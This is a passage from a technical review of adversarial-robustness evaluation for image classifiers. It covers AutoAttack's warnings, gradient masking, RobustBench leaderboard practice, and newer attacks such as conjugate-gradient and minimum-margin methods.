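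AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of defenses that run an optimization at test time, adjusting each image or the network's weights over several gradient steps before classifying the image. An attacker has to differentiate through all those steps to get the exact gradient, which is slow, takes a lot of memory and may give a gradient too erratic to guide the attack.

### The automatic checks

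In September 2021, Croce and Hein added checks to AutoAttack that warn users when the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. A modified copy of the program, hosted on Hugging Face, shows when each check runs.

| When | What triggers a warning | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | The outputs for the same images differ between runs | The standard version does not average over randomness |
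| Before the attacks | The outputs look like probabilities | The DLR loss needs logits |
| Before the attacks | The model seems to run an optimization while classifying | Its gradient may be wrong or unavailable |
| Before the attacks | There are too few classes | Targeted DLR needs four classes, and nine targets need ten |
| After the attacks | Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks | The gradients may be masked |

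The first four checks use only the first batch of images, 250 by default. This is normally enough because they test properties of the whole model. A warning does not stop the program or change the final percentage.

Only the last check in the table can detect a gradient that is nonzero but useless, and it depends on Square Attack, which the rand version leaves out. A user who switches to rand because of the warning about randomness therefore loses both the gradient-free attack and the check based on it.

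### What RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues keep three kinds of classifier off the leaderboard because they know of no standard evaluation that works reliably on them.

- **Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero**, such as those that round the colour values first. Gradient-free attacks still work on them, but less well than gradient-based attacks do on ordinary networks. An evaluator can replace the missing gradient with an approximation, but has to choose it separately for each defense.
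- **Randomized classifiers.** Averaging the gradient over many runs often works but is not always enough. Because the answers vary between runs, even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
- **Classifiers that run an optimization loop at test time.** Evaluating them usually takes a combination of hand-crafted losses.

Excluding zero-gradient models is a small loss, since Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defense that relied on zero gradients alone. Excluding randomized models is a greater loss, because randomness can improve robustness and some certification methods depend on it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them once reliable standard tests exist. Until then, they prefer a leaderboard with trustworthy figures to one open to every defense.

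AutoAttack can give too high a figure even for a model that meets all three conditions. It did so for the k-winners-take-all defense, by more than 11 points, and that defense was the only leaderboard entry with a warning when Croce and colleagues published their paper.

### A front end that hides the gradient

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a much larger failure. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier (the backbone) and trained this front end adversarially for at most one epoch, with a very low learning rate and the backbone frozen. The front end hardly changes the image, and the combined model keeps the backbone's clean accuracy.

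Ordinary PGD nearly stopped working on the combined model, although nothing in the design looks likely to mask gradients. The front end is a standard convolutional network without rounding or other non-differentiable steps, and it has a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients to flow. The training recipe weakened PGD in this way in every case, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several types of backbone.

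Boytsov and colleagues also built randomized ensembles, which pick one of three models at random for every prediction and every gradient. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The backbones had ordinary training, so they have practically no robustness.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
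| Single network | 91 | 0 | 1 | |
| Single network with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Randomized ensemble | 92 | 2 | 76 | |
| Randomized ensemble with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, and the random choice of network does the opposite. With both, neither attack works well, although the model is no more robust than before. This suggests that, in general, a worthless defense can do well under AutoAttack if it makes the scores random enough to disrupt Square Attack and includes a component that masks the gradient.

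The ResNet-18 ensemble with front ends classified 70% of the images correctly under Auto-PGD with averaged gradients followed by Square Attack. The best ensemble of this kind classified 74% correctly. The best figures on RobustBench at the time were 66.6% without extra training data and 71.1% with it.

The front end of these models barely changes the image, so an attack can defeat them by computing the gradient of the backbone alone, while still using the complete model for predictions. Ten PGD steps with five restarts are enough. AutoAttack does not do this because it treats the model as a single unit and has no information about which part to skip.

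The results are more extreme when the backbone has been adversarially trained. In the next table, the gradient-based column gives the accuracy after all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, and the following column adds Square Attack. For the last column, Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack's Auto-PGD on the backbone and gave the resulting images to the complete model. All figures are percentages for 500 CIFAR-10 images attacked at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

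| Model | ε in training | No attack | Gradient-based | With Square Attack | Transferred from the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Single | 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| Single | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| Ensemble | 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| Ensemble | 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| Ensemble | 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

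The ensemble defense with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack would have led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard by almost 20 points if RobustBench accepted randomized models. Its accuracy under the transferred attack is 18.2%. The sampling errors of these two figures, 2.5 and 3.6 points at 99% confidence, are small compared with the gap between them.

The rand version's lack of Square Attack does not explain this failure. When Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack, the accuracy of the ensembles fell by only 1.6 to 2.0 points. That drop is still well above the 0.2 points that trigger AutoAttack's last warning, so the program would have printed a warning if the rand version had included Square Attack, even though the attack mostly failed. On a randomized model, such a drop can also come from lucky runs, so the warning would mean less than it does on a deterministic one.

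The single models in the table are deterministic and differentiable and run no optimization, so they meet all of RobustBench's conditions. AutoAttack's figures for them are at least 17 to 26 points too high. The standard version would warn the user in all three cases, because Square Attack lowers accuracy to 22 to 51 points below the level the other attacks reach.

Boytsov and colleagues give further evidence of gradient masking. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the accuracy of the models with front ends falls slowly and does not reach zero even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where an attacker can replace the image with any other. To test whether randomness alone could be responsible, they also built ensembles of three different architectures, with adversarial training and no front ends. AutoAttack left 29%, 42% and 47% of the images correctly classified, depending on the $\varepsilon$ used in training, while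 PGD on the individual networks left an average of 30%, 47% and 52%. Averaging gradients therefore works against a random choice of network as long as the gradients are useful.

It remains unclear why such a front end masks the gradient. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical errors and found none. Their results show that a differentiable model with ordinary parts can have this problem. They built the models to expose a weakness in the test and do not propose them as a defense, so the results do not show how often real defenses have it.

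### Defenses that adapt or purify at test time

Defenses with an optimization loop look attractive because they can be added to a finished network and adapt to each image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined a range of them, some of which adjust the image before classifying it and others the network. None was much more robust than the same network without the adaptation, some were less robust, and all made classification slower. As with the front end, an attacker can often get around the loop by attacking the static network underneath and using the resulting images against the full defense.

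Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a long computation. The defense adds noise to the image, removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic images), and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. This process is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports that DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022), has a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 under the rand version of AutoAttack.

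*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods that also presents a testing program, reports that such figures are too high. Kassis and colleagues (2025) found two errors in earlier tests of diffusion-based purification: the gradients through the denoising steps were wrong, and each adversarial image went through only one random purification. When they corrected both errors, the measured robustness collapsed. The defense still failed when it took a majority vote over several purifications. Xiao and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with a test framework called DiffHammer.

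The number of trials matters because an attacker can submit the same image again. If an altered image fools the classifier in 30% of runs, a single trial has a 70% chance of counting it as a failed attack, but ten trials have a 97% chance of including at least one success. Which figure is relevant depends on the application. An attacker who needs to get one image past a filter can keep trying, while a car's camera records each scene under conditions that the attacker can't repeat at will. Wrong gradients, however, lead to overstated robustness whether the evaluation uses one trial or ten.

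The 2024 defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions from different layers of the network. The evidence for its robustness was unusually persuasive. It had a high AutoAttack figure, and attacks on it produced meaningful pictures. For example, optimizing a blank image for the class "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, gives an image with cat-like features. This suggests that the attack can follow the gradient, and researchers had previously seen such features in models that really are robust.

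An adaptive attack later that year still broke the defense, lowering its robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The defense's randomness and its way of combining predictions had masked the gradients. A gradient can be informative over long distances, as in the cat experiment, but of little use within 8/255 of a particular image.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

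*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports high robustness for a network trained without adversarial examples. Its neurons behave like coupled oscillators that synchronize, and they start from random states, so the classifier is randomized. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.81%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack's rand version is 76.63%, about 5 points above DiffPure.

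The paper goes beyond AutoAttack and gives the results of several other tests at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, rand version, gradients averaged over 20 runs | 76.63 |
| PGD, 10 steps, averaged over 5 runs | 79.80 |
| PGD, 100 steps, averaged over 5 runs | 76.10 |
| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| PGD on a separate ResNet-50, transferred | 70.59 |

The transferred attack is the most informative result. It uses the gradients of a different network and no information about the oscillators, yet it lowers accuracy 6 points further than AutoAttack does. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of a masked gradient. The paper acknowledges that AutoAttack's figure is not the worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. Its own results put robust accuracy at about 70.6% at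 most, which removes the lead over DiffPure's published figure, itself doubtful after the re-evaluations.

The paper does not combine its attacks. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by about 10 points and the transferred attack lowered it by about 16. If the two attacks broke largely different images, the worst-case accuracy could be as low as 60%.

Square Attack is weaker than AutoAttack here, and the paper presents this as evidence that the gradients are informative. This is weak evidence for a randomized model, because randomness alone weakens Square Attack. On the undefended ensemble of ResNet-18 networks, Square Attack left 76% of images correctly classified even though the real robust accuracy was close to zero.

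Two findings count in the defense's favour. Its accuracy falls gradually with more PGD steps, as expected of a working attack. The rand version also reduces the accuracy of a similar network, whose oscillators have four dimensions instead of two, from 92.06% to 0.03%. The attack can therefore succeed against this architecture in principle. An attack designed specifically for the two-dimensional oscillators would test their robustness much better.

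### Tests of the attack itself

Since a high figure can mean either a robust model or a failed attack, several researchers have looked for ways to test the attack.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022) proposes six automatic indicators based on how an attack behaves as it runs. Three detect zero or missing gradients, predictions that change between runs, and optimization that stops before converging. The others detect attacks that pass through an adversarial example but return a different point, adversarial examples that work on a substitute model but fail on the real target, and attacks that fail even without a limit on the perturbation. Each indicator comes with a suggested repair, such as averaging gradients or running more steps. Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to more than 15 models in three fields of application and used them to find and fix faulty evaluations.

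The indicator for unlimited perturbations would probably flag the front end described by Boytsov and colleagues, because the front end's accuracy stays above zero even at $\varepsilon = 1$. It would be less likely to flag "Ensemble everything everywhere", because an unlimited attack works well against that defense.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) test the attack on a model they have deliberately weakened. For a given image, they keep the defense's internal features but replace its output layer with a new one that has two classes. They train this layer to put the image and random points around it in one class, and a chosen point within the permitted perturbations in the other. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so a competent attack should find one.

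They applied this test to thirteen published defenses that had already been broken. The original evaluation failed the test for eleven of them, and the stronger attacks that had broken the defenses passed. The developers could have discovered that their attacks were weak without inventing better ones. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the modified model may be easier to attack than the original.

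Screening aims to find suspicious models before anyone runs an expensive attack. Auto-ART, the program Talluri presents, combines two measurements. One is the Robustness Diagnostic Index, by Song and colleagues, which measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes. It needs no attack and is about 30 times faster than one. The other checks whether an attack has converged. For the l-infinity norm, and ignoring the limits of the colour range, this measure is

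$$c(x) = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 - \langle x - x_{\text{orig}},\, \nabla f(x) \rangle,$$

where $f$ is the loss and $x$ the point that the attack has reached. It equals the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient at $x$ predicts within the permitted region. A value near zero means that the gradient promises no more progress. A large value at the end of a run means that the attack stopped although the gradient still pointed to an improvement, which can happen if the loss jumps about. The measure has a blind spot, however. If the gradient is exactly zero, so is $c(x)$, and a completely blocked attack looks as if it had converged.

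Talluri reports that the screening correctly identified gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. This figure measures how often an alarm is right, but not how many masked models pass without one, which matters more to someone relying on a clean result. The index also ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, so they agree on about nine out of ten pairs of models. High agreement with AutoAttack helps save time, but an index that agreed perfectly would also repeat AutoAttack's mistakes. Song and colleagues validated the index only on convolutional networks.

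These claims also need independent confirmation. Talluri is the paper's only author and makes at least one mistake in summarizing earlier work. Talluri writes that AutoAttack found overestimates of more than 10 points in most of the defenses re-evaluated in 2020, but it found them in 13 of 49 deterministic models.

### Misuse, or a weakness of the test?

AutoAttack's supporters can reply that many of these failures are misuse. RobustBench excludes randomized models and models with an optimization loop, and AutoAttack warns users about both. Its creators also call it a minimal test. On this view, whoever ignored the documentation is to blame when a randomized ensemble gets too high a figure.

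Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a randomized defense without realizing that the attack could fail. They describe the program's message as an "easy-to-miss warning". The message also recommends the rand version, which implies that switching to it will solve the problem. This was reasonable to believe, because Croce and Hein had successfully used averaged gradients against randomized defenses in 2020.

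A model can be random by accident. Many networks switch off neurons at random during training, and a PyTorch model keeps doing so if the user forgets to switch it to evaluation mode. A user who believes the network is ordinary has no reason to look up the documentation on randomized defenses, so the first automatic check is valuable here, provided that someone reads its output.

The charge of misuse is fair when a user runs the standard version on a randomized model and ignores the warning. It does not fit the paper on oscillatory learning, which used the rand version as intended and still got a higher figure than a simple transferred attack gave. It also does not fit the single networks with a front end, which break none of the rules. For those networks, the warning from Square Attack is the only protection. It would have worked in the cases that Boytsov and colleagues report, but it appears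 only in the program's output, so a reader who sees just the robust accuracy in a paper cannot tell whether there was a warning.

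## AutoAttack as the measure of a leaderboard

RobustBench's organisers mark the entries for which Square Attack triggered AutoAttack's warning, which most papers don't report. They also run the test themselves, which removes many of the choices that inflated earlier figures. The leaderboard still depends on one fixed set of attacks, and each board covers only one kind of perturbation at one $\varepsilon$.

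### From submission to rank

A developer submits a defense by filling in a form in the project's code repository. Croce and colleagues require a model that meets their conditions, a public paper that describes the method, and the trained weights, which may stay private. They then run AutoAttack on the model themselves. They may temporarily list a model without its weights if the developer has already run AutoAttack, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it if the weights never arrive. RobustBench also accepts models designed for certified robustness.

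Each combination of data set and threat model has its own leaderboard. An entry lists the model's clean and robust accuracy, its architecture, where the paper appeared, and whether the developers used extra training data. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the ranking relies on AutoAttack.

If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, the organisers add a separate column with the worst case over AutoAttack and all other evaluations. For example, Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al. combined AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted, and sometimes got a slightly lower accuracy for their own models. For a deterministic model, the lower figure is always the better estimate, so a reader interested in one model should look at that column first.

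Croce and colleagues promise to replace AutoAttack as the leaderboard's measure if another standardized attack consistently beats it on a wide set of models. The new attack must also need no tuning and use a similar amount of computation.

### The boards in 2026

*VanillaBench*, from July 2026, counts 186 models on the four boards below. The figures for 2021 come from Croce and colleagues.

| Board | Models in 2021 | Models in July 2026 | Average robust accuracy in 2026 (%) |
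|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 32.12 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 46.69 |

The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity board is a WideResNet-94-16 by Amini and colleagues (2024), with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. Wang, writing in June 2026, ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) first. This is the network from the human study described earlier, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.71%, so Wang's list is probably out of date.

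The same list ranks a WideResNet-70-16 by Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) first on CIFAR-100 and a Swin-L transformer by Xu and colleagues (2023) first on ImageNet. Newer entries may have overtaken these too. Under Wang's shortened version of AutoAttack, the two models reach 42.7% and 58.3%, and their official figures are probably about half a point lower.

The newest models on the two CIFAR-10 boards date from 2024. The boards are therefore a poor guide to defenses from 2025 and 2026.

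### The case for a fixed measure

Earlier attempts to compare defenses show why a fixed measure is useful. The website RobustML collected developers' claims and relied on outsiders to test them, but Croce and colleagues report that outside evaluations did not come in often enough. Competitions at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018 tested every entry, but they had deadlines and could cover only the defenses that existed at the time.

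DEEPSEC, another benchmark, tested many combinations of attacks and defenses but averaged the results over the attacks. Suppose a defense keeps 90% accuracy against nine weak attacks and 0% against a tenth. Its average is 81%, but AutoAttack's worst-case rule gives 0%, because an attacker who picks the tenth attack always succeeds.

RobustBench lets anyone repeat the test by passing the model, data set and threat model to a single function. Developers cannot weaken the attack by choosing its settings. The 2020 re-evaluation showed how much a common test can change the ranking of defenses.

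Even though the figures are comparable, a model in tenth place may use a better training method than the one in first place. Extra training data gives a model a clear advantage, and a larger network often does too. Some developers also had other aims. Wong and colleagues wanted adversarial training to need little computation, and Sehwag and colleagues wanted compact networks.

### Can developers fit a defense to the test?

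A developer who knows the test can try many designs and keep the one with the highest score. This selection favours any designs that mask gradients, even if the developer does not intend to cheat. Croce and colleagues mention the risk that new defenses will adapt too closely to AutoAttack, but they give no example of this.

An early version of Wang's distance-based defense computed the reference point for each class only from the predictions of the network's existing final layer. It seemed robust, but Wang found that this was due to masked gradients and that an attacker could use the original network as a substitute. Wang then changed both the design and the evaluation, but another developer might have published the first good result.

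There is some evidence against widespread fitting. Croce and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on variants of CIFAR-10, including sets with newly collected images. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on the variants too, so progress on the leaderboard does not come merely from repeated use of the same test images. Fitting to the attacks is harder to rule out. Scionis and colleagues assembled a different pool of attacks, which brought robust accuracy under the l-infinity norm at most 0.5 points below AutoAttack's figure, but the attacks in this pool all use gradients and could miss the same weaknesses.

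The kind of defense matters as well. In 2021 the best entries were still variants of adversarial training, which leaves little in the finished network that could interfere with an attack. For the current CIFAR-10 leader, Amini and colleagues took a trained network and added a step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. K-winners-take-all also suppressed some of a network's activations, and AutoAttack greatly overestimated its robustness. This resemblance is a reason to test the added step with an adaptive attack, though it isn't evidence that the 75.28% is wrong. Such a test is especially desirable because the lead over Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, is only 1.57 points.

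I know of no better safeguard than such attacks, but they depend on volunteers, as RobustML did.

 Croce and colleagues therefore still need outsiders to examine the leading entries, even though they no longer need them for the basic test.

### Rankings at other values of ε

A model that leads at one $\varepsilon$ may rank lower at another. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten values of $\varepsilon$, with 1,000 images each. Under the l2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over the range. Under the l-infinity norm, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two.

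They propose ranking models by the whole curve of robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$. If $\rho_f(\varepsilon)$ is the measured robust accuracy of model $f$, their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_{\text{best}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

The curve $\rho_{\text{best}}$ is for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model in the pool. $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the point where this curve reaches zero. The table compares the two rankings for eight of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under the l2 norm.

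| Model | Norm in training | AutoAttack at ε = 0.5 (%) | Rank | DOI (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | l2 | 77.1 | 1 | 82.0 | 1 |
| Augustin | l2 | 73.4 | 2 | 70.4 | 4 |
| Sehwag | l2 | 73.3 | 3 | 74.2 | 2 |
| Zekai Wang | l-infinity | 71.1 | 4 | 59.5 | 8 |
| Engstrom | l2 | 70.3 | 6 | 63.7 | 5 |
| Gowal | l-infinity | 64.2 | 13 | 54.2 | 16 |
| Jiang | l1 | 62.2 | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l-infinity | 58.9 | 16 | 60.4 | 7 |

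The models that move the most places were not trained for the l2 norm alone. Jiang's rises eleven places and Maini's rises nine. Zekai Wang's model is 12.2 points ahead of Maini's at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ but falls behind it at larger $\varepsilon$. The four models trained only for l2 keep almost the same order. Augustin's and Sehwag's swap places, but they differ by only one image in 1,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

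This weakens the objection as a criticism of RobustBench, whose boards use the threat models that the submitted models were trained for. Only four of the 20 models in the experiment were trained purely for l2, while twelve were trained for l-infinity. When the same 20 models are ranked under l-infinity, each model's place at 8/255 is within two places of its rank by DOI.

Counting how many places a model moves also exaggerates small differences. At an l2 limit of 0.5, five of the models lie between 64.2% and 65.8%, so a change of less than two points can move a model past four others. Some movement is also expected because the ranking at very small $\varepsilon$ is close to the ranking by clean accuracy.

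On ImageNet the leader does change. A model by Rodríguez-Muñoz ranks first at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, by one image, but fourth by DOI. Its curve crosses that of a model by Chen, which is 8.7 points behind at 4/255 but ahead at larger values. Scionis and colleagues observed no other crossing beyond the standard $\varepsilon$ among the l-infinity pairs. A model's RobustBench rank is thus a fair guide to its rank at nearby values of $\varepsilon$, but anyone who expects much larger perturbations needs the curve.

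### Are the perturbations representative?

Lorenz and colleagues question whether AutoAttack is a suitable benchmark and report that its perturbations are easy to detect. If so, a system that screens its inputs could reject many of the images that count as failures on RobustBench, and the classifier's score would understate the whole system's robustness to AutoAttack.

AutoAttack's perturbations can be easy to detect because the threat model limits only their size. Under the l-infinity norm, Square Attack changes nearly every colour value by exactly $\varepsilon$, which leaves a conspicuous pattern. An attacker who faces a detector would look for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues used such adaptive attacks to break defenses that detect and reject adversarial inputs. Detectability therefore doesn't show whether the classifier itself is robust,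 and testing a claim about a classifier with a detector requires attacking both.

The choice of norm is a more serious limitation, because a high rank on an l-infinity leaderboard does not ensure robustness to sparse changes. Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack under the l1 norm, which limits the total size of the changes and so allows large changes to a few values. Gowal's model kept 66.5% accuracy under l-infinity at 8/255 but only 9.1% under l1 at a limit of 12. Jiang's model, trained for l1, kept 35.5% under l-infinity and 52.0% under l1.

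Croce and colleagues accept this limitation and warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use. They run separate leaderboards for common corruptions, which imitate naturally occurring changes. These leaderboards report accuracy averaged over corruption types and strengths, since no attacker is choosing the worst one.

### Different tests under the same name

Wang's shortened test, which omits FAB and uses fewer steps, gives figures about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. The shorter runs could explain this gap, but so could the choice of images, because a random sample of 2,500 images has a standard error of about 0.8 points at 74% accuracy.

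A difference of half a point is enough to cause confusion near the top of the leaderboard. Wang's method raises the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% in the shortened test. That 76.4% is higher than the CIFAR-10 leader's 75.28%, but the two figures come from different tests, so only the 2.3-point gain compares like with like. On ImageNet, the model Wang lists sixth scored 58.5% in the shortened test, slightly above the 58.3% of the model listed first.

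Software can make a much larger difference. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarize results from AttackBench, a benchmark that compares implementations of attacks. It gives every attack the same budget of passes through the network and measures how close the attack comes to the best result from all the attacks combined. For one model, this optimality is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{best}}},$$

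where $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy, $A$ the area under the curve of robust accuracy that the attack produces, $A_{\text{best}}$ the area for the combined result, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ the point where the combined result reaches zero. An attack that never succeeds scores 0%, and one that matches the best result at every $\varepsilon$ scores 100%.

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also found that many libraries return the last point of a run instead of the best one. These results cover only Auto-PGD, so they do not show how far off a complete AutoAttack built from such parts would be.

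RobustBench avoids the problem by using one implementation for all entries, and its installation instructions use Croce and Hein's original code. The objection applies mainly to papers in which a defense's developers ran AutoAttack themselves. A weaker implementation still gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it makes the defense look better than it should next to leaderboard entries.

### What to look for in a paper

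A paper that reports "AutoAttack accuracy" should give enough detail for a reader to check the following points.

- Which norm and $\varepsilon$ did the developers use, and did they train the model for the same ones? Results at other values of $\varepsilon$ help if the model is meant for a different setting.
- Did they run the standard, plus or rand version, and did they use the original code? Any missing attack or shortened run should be stated, along with the reason.
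- How many images did they test? At 60% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000.
- Did they run the same test on the models they compare theirs with, or copy those figures from the leaderboard?
- Did the program print a warning, and how far did Square Attack lower the accuracy after the other attacks had finished?
- Has anyone tried an attack designed for this defense? If the model is on RobustBench, the column for outside evaluations may already contain a lower figure.

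## Single attacks reported to beat the ensemble

Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack on RobustBench if another standardized attack consistently beat it. Several papers since 2021 present a single attack as a stronger or faster alternative. They use "beats" in at least four senses:

- The attack alone gives a lower robust accuracy than the whole ensemble.
- It gives a lower robust accuracy than one of the ensemble's components, usually Auto-PGD.
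- It gives the same robust accuracy as the ensemble with less computation.
- It lowers the figure only when it joins some or all of AutoAttack's own attacks.

Beating one of AutoAttack's four attacks is a weak result, because the other three may break the images that attack misses. Adding a new attack to all four can't raise the robust accuracy, so even a poor attack won't make the combined result worse.

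### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The single attack and AutoAttack have to run on the same trained weights and test images, with the same norm and $\varepsilon$, and the comparison should state how much computation each used. Software and numerical precision can also affect the result, because rounding can change the model's decision on images that lie almost exactly on the boundary. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) reports that newer versions of the Python libraries gave slightly different ImageNet accuracies from those on RobustBench.

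Ignoring these conditions, for example by comparing a new attack's figure from one paper with AutoAttack's from another, can produce errors much larger than the gains in question. For a Swin-L transformer trained on ImageNet, Melamed and colleagues report 59.90% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* reports 57.26%. The two papers' AutoAttack figures differ by 2.1 to 2.7 points on all five ImageNet networks that both tested. Melamed and colleagues used 5,000 images, and the other paper must have used a different number, since some of its percentages are impossible with 5,000.

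### A different search direction

Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) keeps Auto-PGD's rule for halving the step size but changes the direction of each step. Plain gradient ascent tends to zigzag when the loss has a long, narrow ridge. The conjugate gradient method, which mathematicians developed for solving linear equations, reduces this by mixing the previous direction into the new one. With $g^{(k)}$ for the gradient of the loss at step $k$, ACG computes

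$$s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}, \qquad \beta^{(k)} = -\frac{\langle g^{(k)},\, y^{(k-1)} \rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)},\, y^{(k-1)} \rangle}, \qquad y^{(k-1)} = g^{(k-1)} - g^{(k)},$$

and then moves by $\eta \operatorname{sign}(s^{(k)})$ and projects back into the permitted set. The method has strong guarantees for quadratic functions, but they do not carry over to a network's loss. The weight $\beta$ can even be negative here. Many implementations forbid that, but with the ban in place ACG was slightly weaker than Auto-PGD on two of three networks.

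*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* compares ACG with Auto-PGD on 64 RobustBench networks, using the CW loss and five runs of 100 iterations for each attack. ACG broke more images on 63 of the networks. Its median lead was just under half a point, and its largest was 6.1 points, on a network by Ding and colleagues. A single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the networks.

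At each step, the CW loss targets the wrong class with the highest score. On the CIFAR-10 networks, that class changed at least once during the search for 42% of images under ACG and 1.4% under Auto-PGD. In 96% of the cases where ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, the two attacks ended with different target classes. ACG's gain therefore seems to come mainly from trying more wrong classes.

AutoAttack already does this with APGD-T. The paper does not compare ACG directly with AutoAttack, but it lists AutoAttack's published results for eight of the networks it tests. Robust accuracy is higher under ACG than under AutoAttack on all eight, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. The largest gap is on the network by Ding and colleagues, where ACG beat Auto-PGD by the widest margin.

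ACG does better as part of the ensemble. When it replaced APGD-CE, AutoAttack's figure fell on four of the eight networks, rose on two and stayed the same on two. Seven of the results are within 0.04 points of the published figures. The eighth, on an ImageNet network, is 0.32 points lower, but different software could account for some of that difference, since the baseline is a published figure. Yamamura and colleagues later adjusted ACG's direction and step size to create ReACG, which they report has a higher success rate, especially on ImageNet.

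### Different losses

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, drop the denominator of the targeted DLR loss and maximize $z_t - z_y$ for each target class $t$. They tried seven ways of scaling this difference on one CIFAR-10 network, with 20 steps of PGD per target. The attack left 47.81% of the images correctly classified with the unscaled logit difference, 48.28% with a difference between probabilities, and 49.22% with targeted DLR. DLR's protection against rescaling thus makes the attack weaker on a network with well-behaved gradients.

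The minimum-margin attack combines this loss with Auto-PGD's step-size rule. It first targets the wrong class with the highest probability on the original image, and moves to the next class only if the attack fails. MM3 tries three classes with 20 steps each, while MM+ tries nine with 100 steps each. The table shows robust accuracy on four networks that Gao and colleagues trained with ordinary adversarial training, and the running time as a share of AutoAttack's. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

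| Network | AutoAttack (%) | MM3 (%) | MM+ (%) | Time, MM3 | Time, MM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 46.69 | 46.11 | 2% | 24% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.53 | 22.98 | 22.53 | 3% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 47.36 | 49.15 | 47.29 | 1% | 18% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 49.82 | 50.26 | 49.82 | 2% | 27% |

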